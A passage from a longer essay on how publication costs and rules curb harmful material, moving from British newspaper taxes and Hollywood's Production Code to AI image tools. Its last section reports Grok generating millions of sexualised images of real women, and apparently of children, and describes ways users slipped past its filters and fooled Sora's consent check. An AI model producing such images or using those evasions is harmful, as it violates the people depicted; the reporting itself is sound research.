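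Some supporters of the newspaper stamp duty were open about their aims. In an 1836 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Stamp Duty on Newspapers*, Sir Charles Knightley called a "cheap profligate press" one of the greatest curses that could afflict humanity. He wanted to cut the tax on soap instead. Charles Barclay, who seconded him, said that everyone with a vote could already see a newspaper in a public house or coffee shop, and that the cheap papers were aimed at people without one. The harm these men hoped to prevent was largely poor people demanding political rights.

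Publishers had looked for ways around the tax almost from the start. According to *Newspaper Stamp*, by 1724 some were printing news on paper sized between the two sizes named in the law and registering it as a pamphlet, which was taxed at three shillings for a whole edition. Parliament rewrote the rule to close that gap. In the 1830s, some publishers refused to pay at all. Henry Hetherington sold his *Poor Man's Guardian* for a penny, announced on its front page that he published it contrary to law, and reached sales of about 15,000 copies a week.

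The government imprisoned almost 800 people over these papers, for terms of between a week and three months, according to The Peel Web. Thomas Spring Rice, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament in the 1836 debate that within a few months courts had convicted 110 people for selling unstamped papers in shops and 300 for selling them in the street. Printers put false names on their papers, and whenever a seller went to prison, another took his place. Sympathisers across the country raised money to pay the publisher John Cleave's fine. The government's lawyers told Spring Rice that the law could not stop the trade.

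Spring Rice offered one estimate of the illegal trade's size. Officers had seized 40,000 copies of a single paper before its print run was complete. If it printed that many every week, it sold over 2 million a year, compared with 36 million for all stamped English papers. This estimate rests on one seizure, and Spring Rice was arguing for a lower tax, so he had a reason to make the illegal trade sound large. But he was also admitting that his own prosecutions had failed, which a minister would be reluctant to do.

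The penalties failed partly because they fell on people who wanted a confrontation. Fines did not deter offenders whose supporters paid them, and prison sentences gave campaigners publicity. The tax also created a market for illegal papers, which readers could buy for a penny instead of paying seven for a legal one. A deliberate cost like this is least effective against people prepared to break the law. Cobbett lost readers once his paper cost at least six pence, while Hetherington, who was at least as radical, ignored the tax and kept selling at a penny.

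Parliament cut the tax to a penny from September 1836. In the year before the debate, publishers had bought 36 million stamps for English papers. *War of the Unstamped* gives totals of 53.9 million for 1837 and 78.3 million for 1846, which would be increases of 50% and 118%. The true increases may be smaller, because the later totals may cover a wider area than Spring Rice's figure of 36 million. Growth probably still sped up after the cut, since the same source gives 26.3 million stamps for 1824.

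Some of the new stamps probably went on papers for people who had been reading illegal ones. Stamp figures exclude unstamped papers, so they overstate both the growth in reading and the effect of the earlier tax. The Peel Web's finding that newspaper consumption per head did not grow between 1815 and 1835 may have the same flaw. By 1846 railways, steam presses and wider literacy were also helping to sell newspapers, so the figure for 1837 is a better guide to the effect of the tax cut. The *Standard*, a newspaper quoted in The Spectator in March 1836, had expected six times as many readers, and the 1837 figure was well short of that.

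Cutting the newspaper stamp duty to a penny did more against the illegal papers than the prosecutions had. Spring Rice also strengthened the powers to collect it, so evading the tax became both riskier and less profitable, and the unstamped press soon dwindled. The *Northern Star*, the leading radical paper of the following years, paid the tax. Parliament ended the compulsory stamp in 1855, and within months the *Daily Telegraph* was selling for a penny in London.

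### When posting became free

After the taxes ended, publishers still had to pay for paper, printing and distribution. To protect that investment, they hired editors to choose what to print and lawyers to check for libel. These checks also protected people whom a false story would have hurt, but the editors turned away a great deal of harmless writing because they did not expect it to sell.

On the web, a writer can publish without persuading anyone to invest. Most sites put up a post before any employee has seen it, and the volume of posts makes it hard to review them first. By 2019, people were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. The company would have needed about 90,000 people, each watching for eight hours a day, to see all of it once.

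American courts first tried to apply the law of print to online services. Under that law, a publisher is liable for what it prints, but a bookseller is usually liable only if it knows what a book contains. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it did not review what appeared in its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy like a publisher because it removed offensive posts. A company could therefore increase its legal risk by moderating its forums.

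Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. An online service cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, though the author remains responsible for it. The service may also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what it leaves up. The protection has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright.

Kenneth Zeran's case shows how much could depend on identifying the author. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Zeran's telephone number. He had no connection to the advertisements, but he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to the company, and more advertisements appeared. He never identified the author, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section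 230 prevented him from suing America Online, even though he had told the company about the posts.

In Oldmixon's system, Zeran could have pursued the printer. In his case, the author was out of reach and the company was immune, so nobody faced a penalty. The court had serious reasons for upholding that immunity. If a complaint were enough to make a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone objected to, and deleting would usually be cheaper. Forums that couldn't afford lawyers might not exist. Section 230 therefore protects a great deal of harmless speech, but it leaves people in Zeran's position to bear the harm.

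Congress chose a different rule for copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an owner who finds an infringing copy sends the site a notice that identifies it. The site keeps its immunity if it removes the copy promptly. If the person who posted it objects, the site restores the copy after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner goes to court. Sites must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

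This procedure, known as notice and takedown, leaves the owner to find the copies, as the Statute of Anne did. But an eighteenth-century pirate who lost his stock had to pay for another print run, while someone online can post the file again in seconds. Complaining is also easy, so a person who dislikes a lawful post can send a false notice and hope that the site doesn't check. In 2025 Congress extended a form of notice and takedown to intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave sites 48 hours to act.

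Platforms make most of their removals under their own rules. Software compares uploads with known illegal files and flags other posts that look suspicious, and employees or contractors review some of them. Advertisers and users press the companies to moderate content, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act of 2022 also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. Moderators do some of the work that editors once did, but a post that no moderator has looked at usually stays online, whereas a manuscript that an editor was too busy to read went unpublished. Some institutions that still select work before publishing it now limit AI-written submissions because they fear having too much to read.

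It is hard to say whether moderation has made up for what the old costs prevented. Nobody counted the libels that newspaper editors threw away, or those that people never wrote because no one would have printed them. Platforms can report how many posts they remove, but a rise in that number may mean better detection or more abuse. Their figures also miss any abuse that has moved to other sites.

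## The historical record in film

For most of the twentieth century, a feature film cost far more to make than a book or a newspaper. From 1934 until the 1960s, the biggest American studios used that expense to enforce a private set of moral rules, the Production Code. They adopted the code mainly to avoid government censorship, and it kept many legal subjects out of Hollywood films.

### How one office could check Hollywood's films

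The earliest films were short and cheap, and an attempt to control who made them failed. *The Motion Picture Industry* (Bertrand, Evans and Blanchard, 1941), a study for a US government committee, describes how the ten leading companies pooled their patents in 1908. Eastman Kodak helped by refusing to supply film stock to anyone without a licence from the pool. Outsiders bootlegged films and projectors, and by 1912 dozens of new producers and distributors had entered the business. Federal courts broke up the pool's distribution company in 1915. The companies wanted profits rather than moral influence, but a censor would have had the same trouble controlling so many small producers.

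Long films with famous actors cost much more, and the companies that made them bought cinemas to be sure of an audience. By 1940, eight studios made about 70% of American features. Together, five of them controlled only 16% of the country's cinemas, but more than 80% of the first-run cinemas in the main cities, which showed new films first. The United States still had about 110 producers, so the cost of filming had not shut out everyone else. But an independent producer could not easily earn back the cost of an expensive film without the studios' cinemas.

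In 1922, after scandals in Hollywood had strengthened calls for federal censorship, the studios formed a trade association known as the Hays Office. Some states and cities already had censors who could cut or ban a film. Maltby reports in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that more than 60% of domestic film sales were in places with such censors. The association adopted the Code in 1930, and its first principle was that no film should "lower the moral standards of those who see it."

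Enforcement tightened in 1934, when Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose members promised to stay away from immoral films. A boycott in Philadelphia reportedly cut cinema receipts by 40%. The studios then agreed not to release any film without a seal of approval from a new Production Code Administration. Its director was Joseph Breen, a Catholic employee of the Hays Office who had secretly helped plan the bishops' campaign.

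A studio normally sent Breen the script before filming. Within 72 hours his staff replied with their objections and pointed out scenes that state or foreign censors would probably cut. The two sides bargained over changes, and the staff watched the finished film before issuing the seal. When Breen read the script of *His Girl Friday* in 1939, he objected to the word "lousy" and to a hint that one character was a prostitute. He also warned that British censors would reject any character who seemed insane. Five days later, the producer and director agreed to make one such character merely confused, and they cut some drunken journalists whom the newspapers might have resented.

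Breen had no formal power to reject a script, and could only refuse a seal to the finished film. But by then the studio had spent most of the film's budget, and changing a scene might mean rebuilding sets and calling back actors. Settling disputes before filming was much cheaper, so the expense of filming gave Breen's small office a great deal of influence over scripts.

A studio that showed a film without a seal was supposed to pay a fine of $25,000. Bertrand and colleagues thought the fine gave the Code "definite teeth," but Maltby calls it "window dressing," because nobody ever collected it and trying to would probably have broken antitrust law. Losing access to the studios' cinemas was a much bigger threat. Those cinemas paid 45% of all the rental that the eight companies collected in the country, according to extracts from a later Supreme Court opinion in Digital History's *United States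 v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* Bertrand and colleagues concluded that a first-class independent film would be "a financial failure" if it were refused a seal.

Much of what Breen's office kept off the screen would have hurt nobody. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the Code in the 1950s, notes that the Code banned sexual relationships between black and white characters and any suggestion of homosexuality. Breen also defended rejecting stories with a villainous senator or dishonest police. He once suggested that a studio replace the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" to make a film sound less radical.

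Maltby argues that the Code resulted from Hollywood's timidity and did not cause it. The studios wanted to sell the same film to everyone, in America and abroad, so they avoided offending any large group or foreign government. In 1936 MGM dropped its film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, after spending $200,000 on the rights. Lewis considered this a threat to free speech, but Maltby considers it a business decision. If Maltby is right, studios would have been cautious even without Breen, because high costs meant they had to sell so many tickets.

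### Cheap films outside the Code

Other producers ignored the Code throughout its life. *Vulgar views in sterile ideas*, a Times Higher Education review of Eric Schaefer's history of these "exploitation" films, calls them "fast, cheap and inept" and dates them from 1919 to 1959. They dealt with drugs, venereal disease and childbirth, often under the pretence of education. According to *Exploitation Films*, a few cinemas in poor city districts showed them constantly, but their best customers were ordinary cinemas that occasionally showed them instead of Hollywood films.

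Some of these films reached large audiences. Bright Lights Film Journal quotes a Library of Congress press release that ranks *Mom and Dad* (1945), a low-budget film about sex and pregnancy, as the third-highest-grossing film of the 1940s. Estimates of its earnings vary widely, so the exact rank is doubtful, but Breen's office clearly had not kept the film's subject from the public.

The same threat worked on one kind of producer and not the other because their costs differed. In the economic model, refusing a seal reduced B, the value of success, by closing the best cinemas to the film. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film could earn $200,000 without those cinemas. A producer who had spent $1 million would lose $800,000, while one who had spent $50,000 would still make $150,000. The Code could therefore control expensive films, which were most of what people watched, but anyone willing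 to use unknown actors and poor sets could do without Breen's approval.

Government censors could still stop the cheap films where they had jurisdiction. In Maryland, most of the films the state board banned were sensational ones from small distributors outside the Hays Office, so the public and private systems covered different parts of the trade.

### Why the Code lost its hold

The federal government sued the eight studios in 1938 for conspiring to control the film business. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld findings that they had fixed prices and restrained trade. The Department of Justice's *The Paramount Decrees* explains that the five studios that owned cinemas had to separate them from their distribution businesses. They also had to end block booking, which required cinemas to license several films as a bundle. *The Decline of the Code* points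 out that independent and foreign films without a seal could now open in first-run cinemas.

A court case over a foreign film also ended much of the government's own censorship. In 1950 Joseph Burstyn, a small distributor, got a New York licence to show *The Miracle*, a 40-minute Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that Saint Joseph has made her pregnant. After about eight weeks and many complaints from Catholics, the state began a review and later revoked the licence because it found the film "sacrilegious." In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state could not ban a film on that ground.

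The Supreme Court had held in 1915 that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press. In Burstyn's case, the state's supporters again argued that film was a large business run for profit. The Court replied that publishers also sell books and newspapers for profit. It objected more strongly to requiring permission before speech than it would have to punishing speech afterwards, but left open whether states could license films to keep out obscenity. In 1961 it ruled five to four that some advance censorship was still lawful. By 1965 only four state boards were still active, down from seven in the early 1950s.

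The ruling in Burstyn's case did not apply to the Code, because the Constitution limits governments, not trade associations. But the studios had accepted the Code to hold off government censors, and they had less reason to obey it as those censors grew weaker. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy with frequent talk of virginity, without a Code seal. The company temporarily left the trade association to avoid a fine. Many cinemas refused the film, but it did very well in those that showed it. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* describes how Breen's successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, then approved stories that the office had earlier called impossible, partly because he feared that more producers would release films without his approval.

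Gomery (2023), in *Hollywood Studio System Is Transformed*, calls the Paramount ruling "almost irrelevant" to the end of the old studio system, because the loss of customers was already breaking up the cinema chains. Weekly attendance peaked in 1946 and then fell by half, as young families moved to suburbs far from the city-centre cinemas. In his account, the studios loosened their moral rules to win back an audience.

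The order of events suggests that the law mattered more than he allows. Maltby found that in 1938, soon after the government sued, the Hays Office began limiting Breen's authority because it feared that this authority would look like part of the conspiracy. Breen's staff then became more careful about objecting to political subjects such as Nazi spies. A shrinking audience cannot explain this first retreat, because attendance had not yet peaked, but it probably helps explain why the studios went so much further in the 1950s.

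A fall in the cost of films explains much less. Colour film became cheaper in the early 1950s, but *The Robe* (1953) cost $4 million, and Gomery says that for decades afterwards nobody could make a high-quality feature and distribute it widely without a major studio's money. High costs therefore kept subjects off the screen only while producers also depended on a few cinema owners who had agreed on what to refuse.

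Private pressure could still hurt a film after the legal changes. *Baby Doll*, about a man's teenage bride, came out in 1956 with a Production Code seal. Catholic leaders condemned it, and some threatened six-month boycotts of cinemas that showed it. Its director, Elia Kazan, said it never made a profit, though one historian suggests it was simply mediocre. Similar attacks on *The Miracle* had probably sold tickets by making an obscure film famous.

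Hollywood gave up the Code in 1966 and introduced age ratings in 1968. Cinema owners had resisted the idea in the 1950s because they did not want to turn away teenagers, who were among their best customers. A rating allows adults to see a film that may be unsuitable for children, whereas the Code had limited both to the same films. Ratings are closer to Surden's principle of least constraint, although they rely on someone at the door to check ages.

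### Checks that investors still require

Expensive films still go through private checks before release. A distributor usually requires the producer to have errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. Before issuing the policy, the insurer expects a lawyer to read the script and confirm that the producer owns the story. The producer must also get permission from people who appear in the film and from the owners of any music, a process called rights clearance. A bank may want another company to guarantee that the film will be finished, and the guarantor monitors the budget and filming.

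These firms want to avoid losing money, so their checks mainly protect people who could sue. The checks do much less to protect the dead, whose families generally can't sue for libel on their behalf, or viewers who come away believing something false.

Insurers also stopped lawful films. American copyright law allows some use of other people's material without permission, known as fair use, but insurers long refused to cover documentaries that relied on it, more because the law was uncertain than because the clips did any harm. Filmmakers paid for clips they were entitled to use, or cut them. *Eyes on the Prize*, a television history of the civil rights movement, went out of circulation for years because its licences for old footage and music had expired. In 2005 groups of documentary makers published guidelines on fair use, and within about two years the main insurers had begun to accept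 fair use claims based on them.

### Uncensored films at home

Video recorders reached British shops in 1978. They let distributors reach an audience without a cinema, though they did not make films much cheaper to produce. Cinemas needed licences from local councils, which normally expected them to show only films that the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC) had approved. Shops that rented out cassettes faced no such rule.

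Large distributors stayed out of the video market at first because they feared that video would reduce cinema sales and encourage piracy. The BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act* says that this left the market to small companies, most of which could afford only low-budget films, including horror and pornography. These companies could sell uncut versions of films the board had cut, and films it had refused to approve. The Conversation adds that households could rent a recorder instead of buying one, so many early users were working-class families.

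In 1982 newspapers began to attack what they called "video nasties." The BBFC offered a voluntary scheme for classifying videos. The large companies joined, but the small ones, whose films had caused the complaints, did not have to. Prosecutors could use the Obscene Publications Act of 1959, but only after a film was on sale, when many copies were already in people's homes. One court might also convict a dealer over a film that another court had found acceptable.

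The Director of Public Prosecutions tried to clarify the law by listing films he thought might be obscene. The list changed every month and named 72 titles in all, 39 of which led to successful prosecutions. According to the National Library of Scotland's *The video nasties controversy*, police could also seize and destroy another 82 titles without prosecuting anyone. Officers often judged a film by its cover or title, and they confiscated *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, a musical with Dolly Parton, and *The Big Red One*, a war film.

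Supporters of a new law relied heavily on a report that 37% of children under seven had seen a video nasty. Brian Brown, whose research unit had worked on the inquiry, said the unit had rejected the whole document and that someone else had written it without them. Another researcher, Guy Cumberbatch, asked schoolchildren about films he had made up, and more than two-thirds claimed to have seen one. Children may well have watched violent videos, but surveys that asked them could not show how many.

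Parliament passed the Video Recordings Act in July 1984 with little opposition. It required distributors to submit most videos to the BBFC, which could give a film an age rating, demand cuts or reject it. It became a crime to supply an unclassified video, or to supply a classified one to a child below the age on its label. Sport, religious, music and educational videos were generally exempt. Because so many films were already on sale, the government set a series of deadlines, the last in September 1988, for classifying them or taking them off the shelves.

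### What the Act achieved

The Video Recordings Act ended the legal trade in unclassified films, which neither the voluntary scheme nor the prosecutions had done. It worked because officials could find a shop and inspect its cassettes, much as they could find an eighteenth-century printer's premises and press. The Act also gave parents consistent age labels. But collectors kept copying and exchanging banned tapes, and nobody measured how many viewers moved to that market.

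It is much harder to say whether the Video Recordings Act reduced violence or protected children. Its supporters had no reliable count of how many children were watching these films before 1984, so later figures had no baseline. Newspapers had blamed particular crimes on videos, but someone who committed a crime after watching a horror film might have committed it anyway. The press lost interest once the law had passed, but the end of its campaign is not evidence that the law worked.

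The losses are easier to identify. Most of the 72 films are now on legal sale in Britain, many of them uncut. *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* contains little gore, but it got its BBFC certificate only in 1999, 25 years after its release. Police also seized work by Wes Craven and Sam Raimi, both of whom became famous. The later releases suggest that keeping these films from adults had prevented little harm, though they do not prove that the films were suitable for children, since the films still carry age limits.

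Some of the objections were sounder. The BBFC notes that a few of the videos contained scenes that broke animal cruelty laws, which protect animals regardless of who watches the film. A narrower rule could have dealt with such scenes and with sales to children without letting officials ban fictional violence for everyone. Classification also brought back a cost barrier, because the BBFC charges distributors a fee based on a film's length. The fee is a small expense for a studio hit but a serious one for an obscure film that may sell a few hundred copies.

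In August 2009 the British government discovered that it had never been able to enforce the Video Recordings Act properly. A European directive required member states to notify the European Commission of draft technical rules, so that other countries could object to barriers to trade. Britain had not notified it of the Act in 1984, and under European case law a government could not enforce such a rule against anyone without having done so. Officials found the mistake while preparing new rules for video games.

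Prosecutors had to stop bringing cases under the Act, though obscenity law still applied. The video industry's trade association asked its members to keep submitting films. In January 2010 Parliament repealed the Act and revived it in the same words, this time after notifying the Commission. The Court of Appeal later refused to reopen old convictions.

For 25 years, distributors had obeyed a law that a well-informed defendant could have challenged. In the economic model, the chance of punishment they perceived deterred them, and nobody had told them that it might be zero. The five months without enforcement were too short, and too widely expected to end, to reveal what the trade would have done without a law. The episode does show a weakness that a cost barrier lacks, because failing to notify the European Commission could undermine the law but could not have made films cheap to produce.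 However, Parliament was able to repair the law within months, and it could not have reversed the spread of video recorders.

### From approval to removal

Digital cameras later lowered the cost of filming itself. Filmmakers no longer had to buy film stock or send it to a laboratory, where the staff could refuse to print something they thought illegal. Sean Baker shot *Tangerine*, a 2015 cinema release, on iPhones. YouTube, which opened in 2005, let people publish a video without finding a distributor or buying the insurance a distributor would require.

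Expensive films still mostly reach viewers through companies that choose what to show. A federal court ended the Paramount decrees in 2020, and SlashFilm's *Paramount Lost A Supreme Court Showdown That Changed Movie Theaters Forever* observes that studios were already showing their own films through streaming services. A streaming service that buys a feature normally asks for the same clearances and insurance as a cinema distributor. People who upload their own videos face no such check. Britain's Video Recordings Act covers discs and tapes but not online video. For online video, the Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess risks, protect children and take down illegal material when they become aware of it.

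Removing material after release has the same weakness as the obscenity prosecutions of 1982, and copies now spread much faster. In March 2019 a gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The company said fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and none of them reported it while it was running. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down. Over the first 24 hours, the company removed 1.5 million copies that other users had tried to post.

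Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million of those copies during uploading, before anyone could watch them. This was a form of checking before release, at a speed no human censor could have matched. But about 300,000 copies still got through, some because users had edited the video enough that the software failed to match it. Matching also works only after someone has identified the original, so it can't block a new video, including one that a user has just made with AI.

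## Observation of AI image and video tools

Faking a real person on film was slow and expensive until recently. To put the actor Peter Cushing in *Rogue One* (2016), 22 years after his death, artists filmed another actor and replaced that actor's face with an animated version of Cushing's. The work took months, the film cost about $200 million, and the studio had permission from Cushing's estate. In 2018 the news site BuzzFeed faked a speech by Barack Obama with free software, but this took a professional editor and about 56 hours of computer processing.

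In late 2025 OpenAI charged developers 10 cents a second for video from its standard Sora 2 model, and Google charged 40 cents a second for Veo 3. A ten-second clip therefore cost between $1 and $4. Still images cost less. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that a clip from Wan, a family of Chinese models, costs about 17 times as much as an image.

Someone who wanted to humiliate a real person with a fake sexual picture faced other barriers too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps: finding a suitable tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the picture in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and the user had time to reconsider before publishing.

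Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, removed most of these steps on the social network X. After xAI rolled out image editing in December 2025, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a one-line request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

### Grok's image flood

The result was close to a natural experiment, in which events change people's circumstances as a researcher would in an experiment. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, a 14-fold rise.

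The 14-fold rise is a poor measure of the effect of low cost alone, because images did not become cheaper on 31 December. Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini that day, and many more people learned what the tool would do. This fits Mowshowitz's suggestion that people are slow to exploit an opening. Musk, who owns the platform, also treated such pictures as a joke, which weakened any social norm against asking for them and may have contributed to the rise.

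Two teams estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

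Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The Times looked only for women and chose a conservative figure, while the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error in the Center's main estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. Sampling error matters more for the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 pictures. The true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age.

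Neither team assessed consent. Both classified finished images, so a bikini picture that a woman requested of herself counted the same as one that a colleague requested of her. A picture also counted if the original photograph had already shown swimwear. Requests for pictures of oneself were probably a small share. Fontana and colleagues later examined 1,526 sexualised requests and found only 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown. But they collected those requests after X had restricted the tool, and the mix may have been different in early January.

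Even the lower estimate is very large by earlier standards. MrDeepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Those videos took more work to make, and many were more explicit than a bikini picture, so the totals aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that many people who would never have joined such a forum were willing to request an image when it took only one typed sentence.

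### A price, then a prohibition

X first responded by restoring a price barrier, limiting image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 (8 January according to Conger and colleagues). The University of Oxford's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* (2026) criticised the change for apparently turning non-consensual sexual images into a premium service.

Conger and colleagues report that the change significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, provides data for a rough estimate. Verified users, most of whom pay for that status, made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%.

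Days later, on 14 January, X said it would block everyone, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Futurism, X and xAI also promised to block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

| Period | Controls on Grok's public account | What researchers measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Free to use | About half of images showed people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |
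| 31 December–8 January | Free until the last day or so | 4.4 million images, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women | Conger and colleagues |
| 13–14 January | Subscribers only, block arriving | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |
| 19 February–27 March | Subscribers only, with block | About 3% of image conversations contained a sexualised request that Grok carried out | Fontana and colleagues |

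Nobody published a measurement for the few days when the paywall was the only new control. The share of images showing minimal attire had already dropped below 10% by about the time X announced the block, so the paywall could have contributed. But there is no obvious reason why subscribers would want fewer such images than other people. AI Forensics attributes the drop to safeguards, and xAI may well have switched some of them on before announcing them. Most likely, the paywall reduced the number of images of every kind, while the block reduced the proportion that were sexual.

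The paywall also affected harmless users. About half of the pictures in the earlier sample did not show anyone in minimal attire, and only subscribers could still make those. The paywall was also a weak deterrent for anyone determined, because a subscription is a fixed monthly fee and each extra picture costs nothing more. It may be more useful for tracing offenders, since subscribers leave payment details.

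The last row of the table does not show that abuse fell from half of all images to 3%, because the two studies measured different things. AI Forensics classified images by clothing, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. From 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, a language model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they could not measure the restrictions' effect.

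Its data are more useful for showing who remained. The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who had asked more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth, or about 34 each. The economic model predicts roughly this pattern when a control removes casual users and leaves those who care most, though a few people may have accounted for a large share of cases before January as well.

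Users could also work around the block. In January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later sample, only 5% of the sexualised conversations involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 60% involved making an outfit more revealing, for example by undoing buttons. Other users asked for transparent fabric or a different pose. Many of these requests look innocent alone, so a filter has to consider the original photograph and the whole conversation. One strict enough to catch every such request would also block a good deal of ordinary photo editing.

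X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, which continued to make sexual images in private, so anyone who wanted to move there from X did not have to change supplier. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the app and website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that it was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X. Those conversations were not a random sample of private use, and there is no count of how many people moved from X.

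Governments acted at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January, the day Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. French and Californian authorities also opened investigations, and the European Commission later began a formal one. The published counts do not separate countries, so they can't show how the national blocks affected output. X announced the prohibition two days after the blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation, so the threat of more blocks was probably part of the reason it went beyond a paywall.

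### Permission in Sora 2

OpenAI tried to build consent into its Sora video app from its launch on 30 September 2025. Its policy was that users could put a living person in a video only if that person had opted in by recording a short clip of their face and voice, which the app used to copy them and check their identity. People who opted in chose who could use their likeness and could later withdraw it. Film insurers ask for similar permissions, but Sora's policy gave control to the person depicted.

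The policy failed in several ways within weeks. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported fooling the identity check within a day with deepfakes of well-known people. Videos of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared although he had never opted in. The policy also did not cover historical figures, and after users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped generating his likeness at his estate's request.

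On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA (the actors' union) and several talent agencies. The company expressed regret over the videos of Cranston and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in. The fix took only three weeks, but Cranston had a union and an agency to complain on his behalf, which most people whose faces appear in fake videos do not have.

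These are separate incidents, not a sample like those researchers took from Grok, so it is hard to say how often Sora's consent policy failed. By default, Grok users could use anyone's photograph until X prohibited that particular use, while Sora was supposed to block a living person's likeness until that person agreed. Sora's default burdens the person depicted less, because they do not have to discover the abuse first, but it also rules out some legitimate uses, such as satire of a politician who would never opt in.

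OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, reportedly to free computing power for other products. The consent system therefore never had a long trial, and OpenAI's competitors kept selling video generation tools.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the main legal replacement is the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 409 votes to 2, according to NAAG's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of being notified. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a platform at $53,088 per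 violation.

An earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues gave good reason to think that platforms needed a penalty to make them remove nude images posted without consent. In three weeks, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those they reported as copyright infringement, for which it could lose its legal immunity.

But the Act leaves large gaps. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual conduct, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. It punishes publishing an image but not creating one, so it does little about pictures that a user makes in a private app and keeps. The removal duty applies to platforms that provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), so it may not cover a tool that returns a picture only to the person who asked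 for it. As with copyright notices, the victim also has to find the image before requesting its removal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, began by sending warning letters to 12 websites that offer to undress people in photographs. In September 2026 it was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No fine appears to be public as of late 2026, so it is too early to know whether the deadline works.

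Prosecutors have moved faster, though against few people. CP24's *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they charged two men over fake sexual images and videos of celebrities that had drawn millions of views. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a report by the legal newsletter Court Watch, counts at least three successful prosecutions by July. Each offender had targeted several women, and Court Watch doubted that the law would reach an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a single picture.

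The first sentence under the Act came in September. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. This severe penalty covers much more than making fake pictures, so it gives little indication of what someone could expect for making only fake pictures.

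In the model's terms, F can now be very large while q remains tiny. The sample of Grok conversations alone contained 839 people who got a sexualised picture in about five weeks. Many of them live outside the United States, and many of the pictures were probably legal there, but the handful of convictions is still small compared with the number of people making such images.

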